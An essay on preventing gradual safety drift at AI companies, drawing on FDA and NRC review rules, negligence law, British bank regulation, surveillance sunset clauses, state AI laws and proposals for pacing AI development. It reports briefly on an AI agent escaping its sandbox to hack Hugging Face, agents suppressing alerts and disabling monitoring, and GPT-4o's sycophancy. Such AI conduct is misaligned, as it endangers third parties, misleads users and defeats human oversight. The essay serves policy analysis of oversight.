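A hypothetical company tests how often its model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure in a simulation. The model it fully reviewed in January succeeds in 20 percent of trials. The company considers a model with a 50 percent success rate too dangerous to release, and it repeats the full review whenever the rate has risen by at least 10 percentage points. It then prepares eight updates, each with a success rate 4 points higher than the version before.

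| Update | Success rate (%) | Rise since previous version | Rise since last full review | Rise since January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 4 | 12, review | 12, review |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 16, review |
| 5 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 20, review |
| 6 | 44 | 4 | 12, review | 24, review |
| 7 | 48 | 4 | 4 | 28, review |
| 8 | 52 | 4 | 8 | 32, review |

If the company compares each update with the previous version, it never repeats the review, so it releases a model that it would have rejected in January. If it compares each update with the last version that had a full review, as the FDA does, it reviews updates 3 and 6. Both are below 50 percent, so it may reasonably approve them, but update 8 then exceeds the limit before another review is due. If it compares each update with the January version, it catches update 8 but has to do six full reviews.

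The NRC's treatment of radiation doses suggests an arrangement that requires less work. The company could keep the last full review as its baseline and also check every update against the fixed limit of 50 percent, which takes only the one test. It would then fully review updates 3 and 6 and stop update 8.

### Limits of the method

These reviews can catch a problem only if the company measures something the problem affects. OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 did not track sycophancy, so comparing GPT-4o's results with those of any earlier version would not have revealed it. The FDA tells manufacturers to reconsider if routine tests produce surprising results, and the NRC's criterion covers new types of accident, but both rely on somebody anticipating the problem or finding it by chance. Australia's registry relied less on this because it recorded whether patients had another operation,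 for whatever reason. It therefore picked up a bad implant before anyone had to explain what was wrong with it.

Baselines also go out of date. Every current model is vastly more capable than GPT-2, so a comparison with it would not help anyone choose between two versions of GPT-6. Tests that were hard for an old model may be trivial for a new one, so a company eventually has to replace them and cannot compare old and new scores directly. If it has kept a copy of the old model, it can run that model on the new tests. Otherwise someone has to choose a new baseline, and a company under pressure has an interest in choosing a recent one.

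Review takes time as well. Federal environmental impact statements took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality in about a year. The FDA requires a new clearance even for changes meant to make a device significantly safer, so patients may have to wait for the improvement. Letting companies act first and report later, as the NRC does, avoids most of the delay, but a reporting interval of 24 months would be too long for AI, since GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for only 21 months.

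The people who bear these costs often get the rules relaxed. When the FDA tried to update its guidance on device changes in 2011, manufacturers objected that the update would greatly increase the number of applications. Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the guidance by law the next year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The NRC estimates that its 2026 proposal, with 17 main provisions, would save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

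That proposal is one of 27 rules that the NRC is writing or revising under a 2025 executive order. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the rules' cumulative effects. They asked for baseline data on radiation exposure and safety performance, and asked which results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed.

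## Rules that make a named person decide

A review can show that small changes have added up to something dangerous, but somebody has to act on it. When many people have contributed a little, each can reasonably regard acting as someone else's job. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

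### "Nobody decided" as an excuse

Thompson proposed judging each person's responsibility separately. Under his test, officials are responsible for a result if something they did or failed to do contributed to it, and if they were not excusably ignorant or acting under compulsion. Several people can meet this test for the same outcome, and that does not make any of them less responsible. He rejected the two usual answers. One holds the person at the top responsible for everything, including things that person could not have known about or prevented. The other holds the whole organization responsible, which gives no particular member a reason to behave differently.

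Ignorance is the most important excuse in cases of drift, but Thompson accepted it only from officials who had no reason to know better. The head of a large organization is expected to foresee that certain kinds of mistakes are likely, even if not each particular mistake. By this standard, Boeing's Michael Teal isn't excused just because nobody told him that MCAS relied on one sensor. It also matters whether he had reason to suspect that such facts weren't reaching him.

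This is a serious objection to relying on the four questions alone. "Not decided" describes how an outcome came about, and people who want to avoid blame have a reason to favor that description. They can even make it true by dividing up the work so that nobody sees the whole, or by asking not to be told. But blame can also keep problems hidden, because an engineer who expects to be punished for a burned O-ring has a reason not to report it.

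Courts faced this problem long before Thompson named it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient in California woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The state's supreme court let him sue them all and left it to them to explain what had happened.

Negligence law asks whether a person or organization took reasonable care to prevent a kind of harm that it could have foreseen. The injured person doesn't have to find the meeting at which someone chose to be careless, and an employer is liable for carelessness by its staff in the course of their work. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

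cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a company could monitor its AI agents for $5 million a year, and each of the year's 20 updates adds a 0.1 percent chance of an accident costing $400 million. One update adds an expected loss of $0.4 million, so nobody reviewing a single update would pay for the monitoring. All 20 add $8 million, which is more than the monitoring costs, so the company would be negligent to go without it. A court that looks back after an accident can consider the whole year, even if nobody at the company did.

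Some courts have added up knowledge in a similar way. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court held that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been wary of the doctrine because it allows a company to be convicted based on knowledge that no single person in it had. Under the doctrine, Boeing would have known about the single sensor, the repeated activation and the ten-second test at the same time.

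Liability is limited because it comes after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation, but that liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else.

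### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

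Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. These are not negligence claims, but the reasoning is similar. Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and nobody suggests that a manager at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. Bonta wrote in his newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), that the company "disregarded red flags".

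*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures are better evidence of what OpenAI knows now than of what it could have foreseen in July.

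The word "knowingly" may also bring back the problem of many hands. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for creating a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, but it required proof that they had known of the danger. If courts apply the same standard to OpenAI, the state will have to show who at the company knew what before the attack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Johnson writes that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got out of their test environments last summer. Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions.

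As a legal defense, though, the point could also count against OpenAI, because a risk that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. Common practice also doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tugs at the time carried none. OpenAI's answer is stronger as a complaint about fairness, but that complaint would be weaker against a law that covered every company.

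### Responsibilities assigned in advance

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered most financial firms. A firm must assign every responsibility on a list to a senior manager approved by the regulators, and it must keep a map showing that the assignments leave no gaps.

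Under the regime, when a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking the steps a person in the position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulators have to prove the failure, because the government dropped an earlier version that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably.

The best example is TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without properly checking whether the supplier's contractors were ready too. Under the earlier rules, there might well have been no individual held responsible, since responsibility for the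 work was split among several companies.

There is little evidence about the regime's wider effect. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated it in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparison group. Fines on senior managers have been rare, which could mean that managers became more careful or that the cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving the regime's burden on firms.

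Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already has something similar. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. In 2024 the officer's post passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, both of whom had helped discover the scaling laws. Scientists of their standing are likely to understand the risks, but they have also been among the people most responsible for the company's progress, which the officer is supposed to check, and no regulator can fine the officer for a mistake.

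### Permissions that expire

An expiry date on a permission forces a decision even if nothing has gone wrong. Someone with the authority to grant the permission must renew it by that date, or it ends. This counters drift, because an arrangement without an expiry date usually continues until someone takes the trouble to stop it.

The same device has worked differently in American surveillance law. In 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government 16 new powers that would expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 permanent. It kept renewing another, which let investigators demand business records. Congress passed the May 2011 renewal just before the deadline, while President Barack Obama was in France, and his staff signed it for him with a mechanical pen.

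Two years later, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been using that power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When the power came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. In 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed. The expiry date had been just as binding in 2011, but the public did not yet know how the agency was using the power.

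Expiry could work well for AI agents' permissions, which users now tend to grant once and forget. Google's Android system already withdraws an app's permissions if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months. A programmer with 30 standing rules that each lasted a month would face about one renewal a day, instead of dozens or hundreds of prompts. If each renewal listed what the agent had done under the rule, the programmer would have a basis for deciding whether to renew it. Much shorter periods would bring back so many prompts that people would stop reading them again.

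### State laws and the White House Accord

American rules for AI developers mostly force a company to publish something or to hire someone:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A material change to the company's safety framework, and a review at least once a year | The developer, which must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
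| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The developer, which must report it within 72 hours | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The calendar, once a year | The developer and an independent auditor | The developer has broken state law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026 | A deadline of December 31, 2026 | Six companies, which must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | No legal penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |

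The three state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act also requires them to publish safety frameworks (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards on internal controls are due January 31, 2027, according to the same article, a month after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

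SB 53's duty to justify changes is the most relevant to drift, because a company can no longer quietly weaken the framework it has published under the law. But the company has to explain only each separate change, not how much the framework has changed since its first version. The company also makes the initial judgment about whether a change is material. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document for California, so the law may never require it to justify a change to the policy that contains its real promises.

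The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt more, especially now that Anthropic has shareholders who can sue.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so some duties, such as publishing a report for each new frontier model, may not apply to them. But the law requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Without such a date, the threshold could become irrelevant even if no one repealed it.

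The result of an audit in Illinois will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, a company that weakens the framework first will pass.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Laws of this kind give outsiders documents, while embedded evaluators can see the work itself. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI's capabilities and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators in (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to get access similar to that of employees. The security and biology specialists at SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

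EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announces similar arrangements with METR and three other organizations. Each arrangement has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

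Evaluators who only see a model shortly before its release will miss most of what builds up between releases. Amodei's commitment covered "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, and METR's study of Anthropic's research speed suggests that this wider coverage mattered, since the acceleration it found was not tied to a launch. METR had also questioned the wording of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to Brinsa, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outsider with access can therefore catch a gradual change and correct the company's description of it, although redactions may mean that everyone else has to trust the outsider's account.

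At OpenAI, the answer will depend on what the agreed scopes cover. An assessor the company asks to examine one model may never see how it differs from the previous year's models.

Before METR's access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check because it had too few people and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but that rule doesn't cover friendships.

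METR's later report was awkward for a company in the middle of selling shares, which is some evidence that METR can be critical. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR wanted to stop a launch worth billions. Amodei's September comparison with bank examiners does not hold here, because the law requires examiners to be there and their agency can give orders. METR can tell Anthropic's leaders that they face a decision, but it cannot make them decide.

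### Amodei's proposals for legislation

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the overall pace of development. The first, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Most current rules start later, at release. The government could also block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

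This goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft let the Commerce Department stop a model only by persuading a federal court. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. If the department did nothing, the release would go ahead. The imminence requirement is particularly unhelpful against a build-up, because a danger that grows slowly becomes imminent only very late.

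The draft also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would have overridden state laws, and Amodei now says states should be free to go further in most areas.

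The speed limit is the newest of his ideas. Amodei observes that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, covers everything from filtering data to a model that builds its successor without human help, though people often treat it as either happening or not. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the period.

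Anthropic will try a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than Amodei's own recommendation. Amodei replied that Anthropic might lengthen the period, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next.

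Critics doubted that this would slow anything much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to get from runaway self-improvement to extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate the delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
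|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and for the longer period Lifland generously assumed that it covered every incremental improvement. A company that applied the longer period only to models it considered significantly better could avoid it by making a series of small updates, as in the example of the eight updates that never triggered a review. Lifland still thinks even 14 days is worth having, partly as practice.

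Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Lifland believes making very advanced AI safe will take many years, which would require the United States to reach an agreement with China. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks very small, and that a full pause would let authoritarian states get ahead. A waiting period is far too short, whatever its exact length, if Lifland is right, but a few months at the right moment could be very valuable if Amodei is.

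They also disagree about how to control the overall pace. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei is open to that but prefers blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, because companies would then gain by making their models safer. A limit on computing power would be simpler to check, while Amodei's approach would need somebody to judge whether the safety work is good enough.

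A waiting period can end without anyone making a decision. If nobody objects, Anthropic's staff can start using the model on the fifteenth day. A stronger rule would keep the model out of capabilities research until a named executive had read the test results and signed a statement that it was safe to use there.

### What Anthropic paused

Amodei's essay also described delays that Anthropic had already imposed, and some news reports ran them together. There were three:

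- **General release.** Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches. The reason was that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause was to last until they improved, so it depended on a condition and not on a number of weeks.
- **Internal use.** It delayed full deployment of one frontier model among its own staff, and limited the model's use while it did more tests and strengthened its monitoring.
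- **Pretraining.** This was the delay of at least six weeks to its next model.

Johnson's article mistakenly applies the six weeks to the release rather than to the pretraining delay. None of the three withdrew anything from customers, and Rojas (2026) makes this clear about the last one in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. None of them stopped research on better models either. Based on his model, Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low.

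The slower pretraining schedule freed people for other work. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The Straits Times reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. These benefits are larger than the benefit of a few days' delay, if the people stay in their new roles.

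The release pause is the closest of the three to a rule that forces a decision. Anthropic had a standard for its classifiers, found that they fell short, and held the models back. If nobody acted, the models stayed unreleased. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will judge when the classifiers have met it. Anthropic has also set itself deadlines. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to publish a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by December 15, and that it will explain why if it decides not to publish its planned framework on the pace of development in January.

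### Choosing a rule for each kind of build-up

An expiry date would have suited the trials that became permanent. If OpenAI's approval for the ChatGPT demo had ended on December 31, 2022, Altman would have had to renew it knowing that the service already had well over a million users. He almost certainly would have, but OpenAI would have had to ask whether a safety standard chosen for a demo was suitable for a mass product. If Vint Cerf's 32-bit addresses had had an expiry date, his successor would have had to decide whether to keep them in 1983, when changing them was still easy. The successor might not have chosen better, since few people expected the network to grow so large.

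An expiry date is useless for open weights because nobody can enforce it on the copies. Only a rule that requires a decision before release can help. Expiry dates are nearly as hard to apply to long contracts for computing power, because lenders finance data centers based on a promise that won't expire.

Safety frameworks need a rule that someone must justify the cumulative change, as well as each revision. Anthropic's leaders and board approved every revision of its policy, so named people were already responsible for each one. If each new version had come with a signed comparison to the 2023 text, they would have had to say whether they still accepted the changes as a whole. For the automation of research, embedded evaluators seem to be the most useful existing mechanism, because the change happens inside the company and shows up in data that only insiders have.

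None of these rules would clearly have stopped the GPT-4o update or the redesign of MCAS, since named managers approved both. The managers who approved the GPT-4o update discounted the warnings, while those who approved the MCAS redesign never heard them. Naming a person helps only if the rule also makes sure that person hears the warnings, for instance by requiring staff to attach their objections to the document and the signer to answer each one in writing.

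None of these rules covers the combined effect of several companies' decisions. A manager at OpenAI can answer for OpenAI's spending or safeguards, but not for what Google and Meta do in response. Only a government, or an agreement among governments, could make someone responsible for the combined effect.

Even a well-designed rule can become a formality. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the heads of American public companies to certify their financial reports personally. Many of them had their subordinates sign similar certificates first, which spread the responsibility out again. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud there, but Scrushy said he had known nothing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

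People are most likely to sign without thinking when they have to sign often, when refusing would have far worse consequences for them than agreeing, or when someone else can sign in their place. On the night before Challenger's last flight, NASA asked Morton Thiokol to put its recommendation to launch in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it. A vice president in Utah signed instead and faxed the page to Florida.
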